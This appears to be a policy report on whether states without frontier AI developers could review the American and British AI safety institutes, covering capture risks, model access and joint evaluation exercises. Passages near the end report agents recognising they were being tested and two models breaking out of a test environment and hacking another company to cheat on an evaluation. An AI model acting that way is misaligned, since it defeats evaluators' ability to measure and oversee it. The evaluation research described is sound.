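# Can states without frontier AI developers review the AI safety institutes of states that have them?

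## AI safety institutes, capture and peer review

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and within a year five other jurisdictions had set up similar bodies. Their officials work closely with a handful of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A state where a frontier developer is based is a host state. The United States is the clearest case, and the United Kingdom is a partial one. Most other states, and the European Union, are non-host states, even if smaller AI companies operate there.

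That closeness has raised the worry that an institute may come to share the companies' views. One possible safeguard is to have other countries review the institute. Most of them have no frontier developer, so they have less reason to protect one, but they may also lack the knowledge, access or political weight to carry out a review.

### What the institutes do, and what they cannot demand

*AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, lists three functions for the institutes: evaluating AI systems, supporting basic safety research, and passing information among governments, companies and academics. Evaluation is the core function. Staff start from a question, for instance whether a model can help an amateur break into a computer network. They choose or build relevant tasks, run the model on them, and try to draw out its best performance by rewording prompts or adjusting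 settings, a step called elicitation. Then they read transcripts to check that a score reflects the model's ability rather than a fault in the set-up, and write up the result with its uncertainties.

Such tests are most useful before a model's public release, while the developer can still change the model or its safeguards. To test this early, an institute needs permission, known as pre-deployment access. Black-box access lets testers send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets them examine the model's internals. *AI Safety Institutes* warns that the ordinary software connection companies tend to offer may not give enough access for a thorough evaluation.

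Few AI safety institutes can compel developers to cooperate. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 think-tank study, describes the Japanese, British and American institutes as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. They have to ask for documents that a regulator could demand, and they cannot punish a refusal. The main exception is the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can request information from developers and impose sanctions. This difference is partly due to how the institutes were created. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* recounts that Britain built its institute from the ground up, somewhat like a startup, while the EU AI Office grew out of existing institutions and inherited a regulatory agenda that predates the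 public's discovery of generative AI.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* suggests that an institute is better placed to work with companies if it leaves regulation to other agencies, though it acknowledges possible benefits to keeping expertise and regulatory capacity in one agency. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was more critical of the lack of powers in November 2026. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the UK institute, called the AI Security Institute since February 2025, but listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's framework. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the government and a company disagree about safety. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) make the same point in *Britain’s AI Assurance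 Approach Needs a Second Act* about the developers' voluntary cooperation, which lapsed for 17 days that autumn after a reported White House request to hold new models back.

The US center has been renamed twice, but developers still work with it voluntarily. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, which Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) interpreted as a sign that the Trump administration preferred to emphasize innovation. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* page explains, and the center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, lists its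 duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. The center is to act as industry's main government contact for testing, reach voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It is also to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it both tests American industry's products and advocates for that industry abroad.

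### The Network and what its members host

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member. The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government announced the current name and the UK's new role as Network Coordinator in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego.

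When the Network's members work together, they mostly compare methods. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026), members agreed that evaluators should state their objective before they begin, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and build in quality checks. By July the Network had finished its first best-practice document, written for third-party evaluators (outside organizations that test models), according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Early on, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, found no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions, and viewed the Network more as a gathering of separate entities than as an entity itself.

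Only two of the ten members, the United States and the United Kingdom, host frontier AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and most of their closest rivals are American. The United Kingdom has Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but an American parent. Despite this difference, Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, treats the two countries as a pair, on the grounds that both have frontier companies in their jurisdictions and both lead the international discussion. Some of the other eight members have smaller developers, such as Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, so a non-host government may still want to please a national company. The European Union has no frontier developer, yet its AI Office has firmer legal powers over frontier companies than the British or American institute has.

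China has strong developers but is not a member of the Network. When the AI Security Institute tested leading open models on cyber tasks, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Adan and colleagues thought the United States and its allies might be reluctant to admit the Chinese government, and suggested bringing in individual researchers and university centers as associates or observers. China has a rough counterpart to the institutes, the Chinese AI Safety Network, which Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues mention alongside a unit of the EU AI Office in *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (2024). But China is hard to class as a non-host for this purpose, because its companies compete with the ones the American and British institutes test.

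### Capture and peer review

Capture is a public body's drift toward serving the interests of the companies it exists to scrutinize. It can happen without bribery or bad faith. An institute without legal powers has to keep developers willing to share their next model, and staff who know this may soften a report's wording, drop an awkward test or schedule their work around a company's launch date. Each choice can look reasonable on its own. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* notes that close ties with companies raise fears of capture, but that institutes cannot get access to the models without good relations. Close ties amount to capture only when they change an institute's judgments.

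Pressure from an institute's own government is a separate problem from capture by industry, but it can lead to capture. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, two former officials described a recent request that the center's officials report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that under this arrangement findings might be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. Others argued that it might bring the center more prominence and money.

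Capture is hard to detect from outside because a lenient test and a safe model both lead to a report that finds no problems, and someone who has only the report cannot tell which of the two explains it. This is the argument for letting outsiders see how the institute reached its findings.

Governments use "peer review" to mean the examination of one state's public body by officials or experts from other states, against agreed criteria. Reviewers typically read the body's files, interview its staff, compare what they find with the criteria and write a report. They usually cannot order anyone to act on it. Without agreed criteria, the host state can dismiss the findings as foreign opinion.

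### Models, companies and institutes

Reviewing an AI safety institute means examining the public body that tests AI models. It is easily confused with two better-known activities, testing a model and auditing a company. Testing a model means measuring what an AI system does, as the UK institute did with the Chinese models. Auditing a company means examining the company's conduct. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks frontier developers to take in outside evaluators who would examine training, oversight and safeguard practices as well as the systems. Less than two weeks later, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House commitment. It centers on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'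 safety commitments*.

Suppose an institute reports that a new model gives no meaningful help to someone planning a cyberattack. Another model tester would rerun the tasks. A company auditor would check whether the developer's safeguards work as described. A reviewer of the institute would ask who picked the tasks, whether the developer saw a draft, what changed before publication, and whether anyone on the team was negotiating for a job at the company. These inquiries can reach different verdicts, because a captured institute may run a sound test on a question whose answer was sure to please the developer, and an independent institute may make mistakes.

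No agreed criteria for such a review exist. Working from the routes by which a developer could influence an institute, a review would have to cover at least the following:

1. Agreements with developers. Reviewers would read the terms: how deep the access goes, who can end it, and whether the company may comment on or delay findings. They would also look at side arrangements such as the research memorandum between the UK institute and Google DeepMind. Some of the relevant texts are not public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the administration had finalized its voluntary testing framework in August and not released it.
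2. Choice of tests. Which models did the institute examine, for which risks, and which did it pass over? The US center's remit covers American and adversary systems alike, so reviewers could compare how hard it presses each.
3. Handling of unwelcome results. Here they would follow a worrying finding from the first transcript to the final report, and see who heard about it, who asked for a rerun and what the developer did next.
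4. Staff movement. Institutes need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for frontier developers. *AI Safety Institutes* notes that the UK institute hired top researchers from large AI companies. A review would check shareholdings, waiting periods and moves in the other direction.
5. Publication decisions. In August 2026, according to the Associated Press, Congress began asking why the US center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. Silence can have good reasons: the Canadian institute argues for openness in general but would withhold, for example, data sets on chemical or biological hazards. Reviewers would need to see the reason given in each case.

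Existing documents supply some of the criteria. The Network's points of consensus would serve for judging the technical quality of tests, but they cover little of an institute's dealings with developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter addresses those dealings more directly. It says that evaluators should not belong to frontier companies, have other significant business with them, or accept any payment "or other reward" that depends on their findings. A government institute easily meets the ownership condition. The reward condition is harder to meet, because continued access to unreleased models is very valuable to an institute, and a developer can make that access depend on the findings in the institute's last report.

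### Who reviews the institutes now

No other state appears to review these institutes. The Network's public accounts of its work in December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 describe shared methods and open technical questions, but none mentions members examining one another. Scrutiny comes from the Commons committee in Britain, from questions in Congress in America, and from some academics. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the UK institute's accountability as adequate, because of its published reports and open-source tools, and its corrigibility as failing, though it says a law requiring evaluations would transform the corrigibility rating. The paper assesses an institute, as a peer review would, but without a peer review's access or official status. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries into tiers by criteria such as rules for AI agents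 and cross-border cooperation. Its assessment of cross-border cooperation draws on public searches, which cannot show how an institute treats an unwelcome result.

There also seems to be no published proposal for other states to review an AI safety institute. The nearest is in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which sketches an international organization to set safety standards and help governments adopt them. It points to bodies that also monitor whether states follow best practice, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering. But those bodies monitor a state's regulation, and similar monitoring could miss an institute with no regulatory powers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise combines domestic rules with an international agency, to reassure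 governments about how companies develop frontier AI. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the institutes would do the reviewing, with their international network overseeing audits of models, information security and governance practices. Review of the institutes themselves may yet be taken up in talks on a global convention on AI safety. The Commons committee has called for evidence on Britain's part in securing one in 2027, when the country holds the G20 presidency.

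A non-host state would have to meet four conditions to review the American or British institute. Its reviewers would need the expertise to judge whether a test was fair, and access to the institute's records and perhaps to models. Their government would need standing, meaning the ability to criticize a host state, be taken seriously and withstand the political consequences. It would also need the host's consent, because only the host can admit the reviewers, open the files and allow the findings to be released.

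## Whether hosting frontier developers raises the risk of capture

The case for reviewers from non-host states depends on the American and British institutes being more exposed to developers than other institutes are. Nobody appears to have measured that exposure, and there is no publicly documented case of either institute softening a finding to please a company, so the assumption rests on incentives. A developer could influence an institute through the institute's access to models, its recruitment, its government's interest in national champions, or the ministry in charge of it, but only some of these channels depend on where the developer is based.

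### Access to models

The US center's voluntary partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI began in 2024 and continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On May 5, 2026, the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. By May 11, the Commerce Department had removed its page about the new agreements, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

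The UK institute has similar arrangements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to an article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's staff asked for a version of each model without its trained refusals, the ability to switch safeguards off, and permission to train the model further. They also asked for regular conversations with the company's own evaluators and the results of its internal tests. A developer annoyed by a report could therefore retaliate without cancelling the arrangement, for example by delivering the next model a week late or sending less experienced engineers to the calls. Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information from an institute that shares their secrets too widely, particularly if it cannot compel disclosure or does not know what to ask for.

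This channel of capture depends little on where developers are based. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, yet the UK institute relies on their goodwill as much as the US center does. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release in 2026, the UK institute was the only non-American body with access to assess its safety, according to CEPA. If a Canadian or Japanese institute had the same access on the same terms, it would have the same reason to keep Anthropic content.

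A host government does have other means of pressure. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that export controls imposed by the US government in June 2026 led Anthropic to take its newest models offline altogether. But that power did not belong to the US center. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center seems to have tested the model days earlier, and its results had little influence on the decision. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the center, so a developer has less to gain from capturing it.

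Developers also benefit from the institutes, because they receive skilled security testing and can tell customers that a government has examined the product. OpenAI called for a stronger US center in June 2026, about a week before news broke that officials had told the center to stop publishing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A company that values these benefits is less likely to withdraw over one bad result. But a company may also value the testing because it finds the testers agreeable, and OpenAI's support is consistent with either explanation.

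### Recruitment

Location matters more for staff. The AI Security Institute advertises that its team includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A researcher at Google DeepMind's headquarters can join the institute without leaving London, while most non-host institutes would have to persuade the same person to move abroad. CEPA credits these hires with helping to build the companies' trust in the institute, though that trust would also worry a critic. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the US center, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

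Moves from either institute to a frontier developer would be more troubling than moves the other way, but there is little evidence about them, and there appears to be no public count. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, is now founding an AI start-up in San Francisco, but that is different from joining a company whose models the institute tests.

Past employment can also count against an official. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after heiring as director of the US center. It did so after realizing that Burns had worked there, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. A government that screens out one company's former employees could tilt an institute toward that company's rivals, even though this case is hard to describe as capture by Anthropic.

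### National champions

The American government is open about wanting its companies to win. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race that the country intends to win and a plan to export American technology "from chips to models to standards". The center's mandate reflects the same aim. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the center takes part in the Network to promote innovation and reflect American values, and will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. A damaging report on an American model could deter the foreign buyers the government is trying to attract.

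There are some signs that this interest affects what the center publishes. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center keep releasing its research. Both published evaluations cited in Budd (2026) were of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In July, after the order to stop publishing, the center and the UK institute still released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. They found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China.

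A preference for exposing foreign models would explain this pattern, but so would the difference in how the models are released. DeepSeek releases its models openly, so the center can test them without the developer's permission and has no relationship to protect. To test an unreleased American model, the center relies on an agreement. Another reason is that the administration's AI Action Plan told the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and official talking points. Yet Khanna complained that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer reported on propaganda.

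Officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross ordered the center to stop publishing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by Gizmodo. They wanted the pause while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI, which directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. No developer is known to have asked for the pause.

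The American government does not protect every American company. Earlier in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Hosting developers gives a government strong interests in what an institute finds. It may want to favor an industry, punish one company within it, or keep a security weakness quiet, and only the first is close to capture in the usual sense.

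### Parent ministries

The US center belongs to the Commerce Department, whose mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the center to another department, such as Energy or State, because that mission could conflict with safety. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House planned to give the details of its unpublished testing framework only to participating companies, so those companies know more about it than allied governments do.

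The UK institute is in a similar position. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also negotiates commercial partnerships with the companies the institute tests. In February 2025 the department signed a memorandum with Anthropic on using its Claude assistant in public services. ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* notes that the deal was part of the plan that gave the institute its present name. Anthropic was to work with the department through the institute, according to DIGIT, a technology news site.

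The department's later agreement with Google DeepMind ties the two kinds of business together more closely. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* promises both priority access to the company's research tools for British scientists and closer work with the institute. A minister in a dispute with the company over a test would also have to consider the scientists' access to those tools.

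Alongside that deal, the institute signed its own research memorandum with the company. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared data, joint publications and dedicated work between the two teams. The topics include ways of monitoring a model's written reasoning and, according to Google DeepMind (2025), the social and emotional effects of AI. This research is useful, and the company may be the best partner for it. But under the memorandum, the institute's staff may also publish with employees of a company whose next model the institute has to judge.

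OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists them alongside charities and public bodies, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, which is part of that country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. An institute in a state without frontier developers can therefore also answer to a ministry with an interest in industrial growth. Any government that hopes AI will raise national income can create this conflict of interest.

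### Closeness as a source of strength

Close relations with developers may make an institute better at finding faults, because testers who know how a safeguard works can attack it more effectively. The UK's AI Security Institute says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it and the US center non-public tools and details of safeguards when they worked together on weaknesses in the companies' systems. CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all. CEPA also reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The CEPA article's author held a Google-funded policy fellowship, so readers may want a second source for the praise.

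Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and its sister model Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. If close ties to developers led directly to leniency, the UK institute, with its extensive research and commercial ties, should have found fewer. Its much larger budget probably explains part of the difference.

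However, these successes are an easy test of independence, because a developer usually benefits when someone finds a flaw before launch. It can repair the flaw quietly and mention the repair in public. A harder test would be a finding that the company disputed and could not fix before its launch date. Outsiders cannot tell how often either institute has faced that situation, or how it responded.

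The UK institute has one safeguard that would help. *Early lessons* describes staff writing up their methods, and the general form of the claims they expect to make, before they receive a model. This makes it harder to drop an awkward test later without leaving a trace. But the record is internal, so an outsider would need access to the first draft to compare it with the published report.

### What non-host states want from developers

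Governments without a frontier developer also want things from these companies. In October 2025 Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI safety institute as it opened an office in Tokyo. The same month, OpenAI agreed with South Korea's science ministry to explore building data centers outside the Seoul region. In August, Canada's government had signed a memorandum with Cohere, the country's best-known AI developer, on using its technology in public services.

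A government that wants a data center has a reason to avoid offending the company that might use it, since the company can take the investment to a neighboring country. A state without frontier developers may therefore be in a weaker position than the United States, where the developers already have their staff and headquarters. Support for a domestic company could instead bias reviewers toward severity. Canada, for example, might welcome a tough review of an institute that tests Cohere's American competitors.

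Some institutes in states without frontier developers also depend on the institutes they might review. The British and Australian institutes share information on frontier AI capabilities and research findings under a May 2026 memorandum, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. If Australia's institute relies on Britain's for knowledge of the newest models, it could lose access to that knowledge by criticizing the British institute.

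### Britain as an intermediate case

Britain has many of the ties to developers that a host state would have, but few of the powers over them. Google DeepMind's headquarters gives the institute a nearby pool of recruits and gives ministers a company to be proud of. But the American government can restrict the exports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind's parent company in ways that the British government cannot. Britain also depends on the American government's tolerance, as the interruption to the institute's access in September 2026 showed. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall has placed Britain among the "middle powers" in a field dominated by the United States and China, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*.

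Parliament could reduce this dependence. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, proposed a regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harms, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Such a law could apply to American companies that sell in Britain, much as the EU's AI Act does to those that sell in Europe. A developer could still delay its launch in Britain or choose not to launch there. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Britain's position has an advantage, because an institute that belongs to neither AI superpower can act as an honest broker on technical questions.

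### Location or dependence

Comparing the EU AI Office with Japan's institute helps to separate the two explanations. The EU office has legal powers and no frontier developer to host, so it is less exposed than the UK institute on both counts. Japan doesn't host a frontier developer either, but its institute lacks such powers, so any early access it gets will depend on developers' goodwill. In that respect it is more like the UK institute than the EU office.

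An institute's exposure to capture therefore depends on both where it is and how much it relies on developers. Relying on voluntary access gives developers influence over an institute in any country. Being in the developers' home country makes it easier to recruit from them and gives the institute's own government a larger stake in its findings. The UK institute looks more exposed to developers because it has research partnerships with them and lacks legal power. The US center's documented troubles in 2026 came mainly from its own government.

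The remedies also differ. A legal right to test models would free an institute from having to please developers, but the US center would still answer to the Commerce Department and the White House. According to Transformer, the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress, would write the center's current role into law, making that role harder for a hostile administration to eliminate, but would leave its work much the same. That work includes managing voluntary agreements with developers, so the center would still need their cooperation.

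## Whether reviewers from other states have the expertise

A review team with no ties to developers still needs three kinds of expertise to understand the work it is judging. Some reviewers must have run frontier evaluations, so that they know how such tests go wrong. Others must be able to judge whether another team's evaluation was sound. The team also needs people who can audit an institution's independence by tracing who influenced a decision and what they stood to gain. Few people have all three skills, and states without frontier developers are stronger in some than in others.

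### What each kind of expertise would detect

In July 2025, nine members of the Network published a joint test of AI agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to complete a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in detail, including its mistakes, so it can stand in for the kind of document a review team would receive.

Half of the test measured hacking skill. Two models, labelled E and F, attempted 40 puzzles from a set called Cybench and 79 from an easier set called Intercode. Each model had ten attempts to find a string of text hidden in each puzzle. On Intercode, Model E succeeded in about 68 percent of attempts and Model F in about 57 percent.

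A reviewer who had run such tests would want to know whether those scores were too low. A keyword search of the Intercode transcripts found signs of a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file or a timeout, in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. One puzzle told the agent to use "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that such faults may have lowered the scores, but think more capable models would probably have worked around them.

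The same reviewer would check how much computing the testers allowed. Each attempt had a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes, so it was high enough for these two models, but it might be far too low for a stronger one. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that tests with lower budgets can understate a model's cyber capabilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An institute that wanted a less alarming result could get one by setting a low limit, without falsifying anything.

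Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. In the other half of the exercise, which covered fraud and leaks of private information, the English transcripts contained at least seven cases in which an agent seemed aware that it was in a simulation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that this has become more common, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A reviewer needs to have read many transcripts to spot signs of this awareness.

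Reviewers need statistics and patience, but no laboratory, to judge whether the evaluation was sound. In the report's statistical analysis, Model E did worse as testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F was unaffected. The list of key findings reverses the two models, probably because someone swapped the labels. The UK institute's public summary, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the reversal. Smaller discrepancies include Model A's pass rate in English, which is 60 percent in the French appendix and 57.1 percent in the Farsi appendix.

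A careful reader would also notice that two of the charts have no data for Model F on Cybench at the higher token limit. The testers may have run out of time, since they mention time constraints elsewhere, and nothing suggests that they hid a result. But if an institute's report on an unreleased model had a similar gap, a reviewer would ask for the logs to find out whether the run never took place or somebody removed the result.

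Neither of these skills would let an auditor detect a conflict of interest. The report lists 70 contributors without their employers or shareholdings and does not name the models, so a reader cannot tell whether any contributor used to work for the developer of one of the models. An auditor would have to ask for the institute's internal records.

An auditor might also examine an institute's dealings with AI companies. In October 2026, the British government promised the UK institute an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic were to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new national biosecurity laboratory, as EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reported. Although the laboratory is separate from the institute, an auditor would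 want to know whether anyone at the institute helped negotiate the companies' contribution, and whether the institute was testing their models at the time. Finding out would require access to calendars and emails, but no knowledge of machine learning.

### Staff and budgets

An institute's staff size limits how many people it could lend to a review. UK AISI said it had approximately 200 staff in an advertisement for a new director, online by June 2026. That total includes policy and operations staff as well as researchers and engineers. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in late July 2026, days before the office gained its power to demand access to models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

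The table below adds two rougher indicators to these figures, which
Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) compiled from the Network's published reports in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. One is the number of people credited on the July 2025 agent test, estimated from the order of the authors' names. The other is the number of joint tests, out of three, in which the body is recorded as running a model itself. A dash means only that the table has no dated figure for that body.

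| Body | Staff or budget | People credited, July 2025 | Joint tests in which it ran models, November 2024 to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | About 200 staff (by June 2026); £120 million in additional funding (October 2026) | 11 | 3 |
| US center | – | Did not take part | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 36 staff in its evaluation unit (July 2026) | 4 | 1 |
| Japan | – | 3 | 1 |
| South Korea | – | 7 | 1 |
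| Singapore | – | 12 | 3 |
| Canada | – | 9 | 0 |
| France | – | 6 | 1 |
| Australia | – | 14 | 2 |
| Kenya | – | 4 | 0 |

The credits show how many people each body assigned to one project, which may have little to do with the body's size. Australia had more people on the agent test than Britain did. For an earlier joint test, Australia had borrowed researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Other governments could also recruit reviewers from universities and public laboratories, so a state with a small institute could still have a competent review team.

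A review would still take up a larger share of a small institute's staff than a large one's. Sending four evaluators would take a ninth of the EU unit away from enforcing European law, compared with about 2 percent of the UK institute's staff. Computing power is another constraint. Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of dedicated computing power. Its staff could read another institute's transcripts, but they would need someone else's computers to repeat a large test.

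### What the joint tests show

The Network's three published joint tests are the best public evidence of what its non-host members can do, but they all tested AI models, not institutes.

In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. On a set of grade-school math problems, the American team recorded 96.4 percent, the British team 94.8 and the Singaporean team 89.9. The teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They traced the differences to how their software extracted answers from the model's text and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

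The episode can be read as evidence for or against the competence of non-host states. Only Singapore's score changed, and its first figure would have misled anyone who relied on it. But its staff helped find the fault, and their corrected score was within a fraction of a point of the American one. They compared logs and code line by line, as a technical reviewer would when an institute's test is disputed.

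The teams' scores on a reading-comprehension benchmark differed for another reason. The American team scored 82.7, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two teams gave it only basic ones. The lowest score came from the institute of a host state, Britain. That score alone would have understated what the model could do, and Singapore's higher score would have been enough to reveal this.

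Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, published in February 2025. It covered two openly available models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Singapore ran the models in every language, and an automated grader marked the answers. Native speakers then checked the grader's marks. According to Adan and colleagues, the grader's marks differed from the native speakers' more than 5 percent of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9 percent in Japanese.

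A reviewer who knew only English would miss some of these failures. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that in languages such as Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave partial instructions for the harmful act. If the American or British institute reported that a model's safeguards worked worldwide, reviewers from Kenya or Singapore might be better able to check this than the institute itself.

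In the same exercise's cyber test, Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench and on an internal benchmark that France had supplied. Mistral is a French company, so a French public body provided part of the test for a French model. There is no sign that this affected the result, but it shows that an audit of independence would have to cover non-host institutes too if they acted as reviewers.

Participants divided the work more widely in the July 2025 agent test. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks, and Britain led the part on hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the hacking tests, and staff from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyze the results. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. South Korea ran one model five times at each of eleven temperature settings to see whether its safety changed.

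France's contribution was closest to a reviewer's critique. The testers had used a grading model to identify the kind of task the agent had faced and to decide whether it had behaved acceptably. French staff pointed out that the testers already knew the kind of task. They rewrote the instructions to remove that question and add one about whether the agent's tools had failed, then tried the new version on a model they hosted themselves. Checking for tool failure matters because if an agent doesn't commit fraud when its software crashes, that doesn't show it is safe.

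These three tests give good evidence that several non-host institutes can judge another team's evaluation, but more uneven evidence that they can run one. Singapore matches Britain, having led and run models in all three tests, and Australia ran models in two. Canada and Kenya are not recorded as running any. National wealth does not explain the difference, since Canada is rich. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may leave out work that participants did, and Canada may have chosen to specialize in translation and analysis.

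None of this is experience with an unreleased frontier model. The pilot's organizers acknowledged that two of its three benchmarks were probably too easy for the model, and chose them mainly to practice working together. The cyber tests used openly available models. The UK institute, by contrast, has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the 2025–26 annual report of its parent department, DSIT. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025, and the work has become harder since then. In July 2026, Stan reported, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked another company to cheat on an evaluation. A reviewer who has never contained a model like that would find it hard to judge whether an institute's precautions were adequate.

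Non-host institutes have written about testing methods. For the Network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, Singapore's institute published guidance on testing whole AI systems, including how to build realistic test environments, according to the AI Security Institute. For evaluators with limited time, computing power and access, the French institute recommended first establishing which decision a test will inform, and starting with light tests before going deeper. A review team with a few weeks and a small budget would face the same limits, and could apply this advice by starting with the two or three findings that mattered most to a model's release.

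### Shared tools and methods

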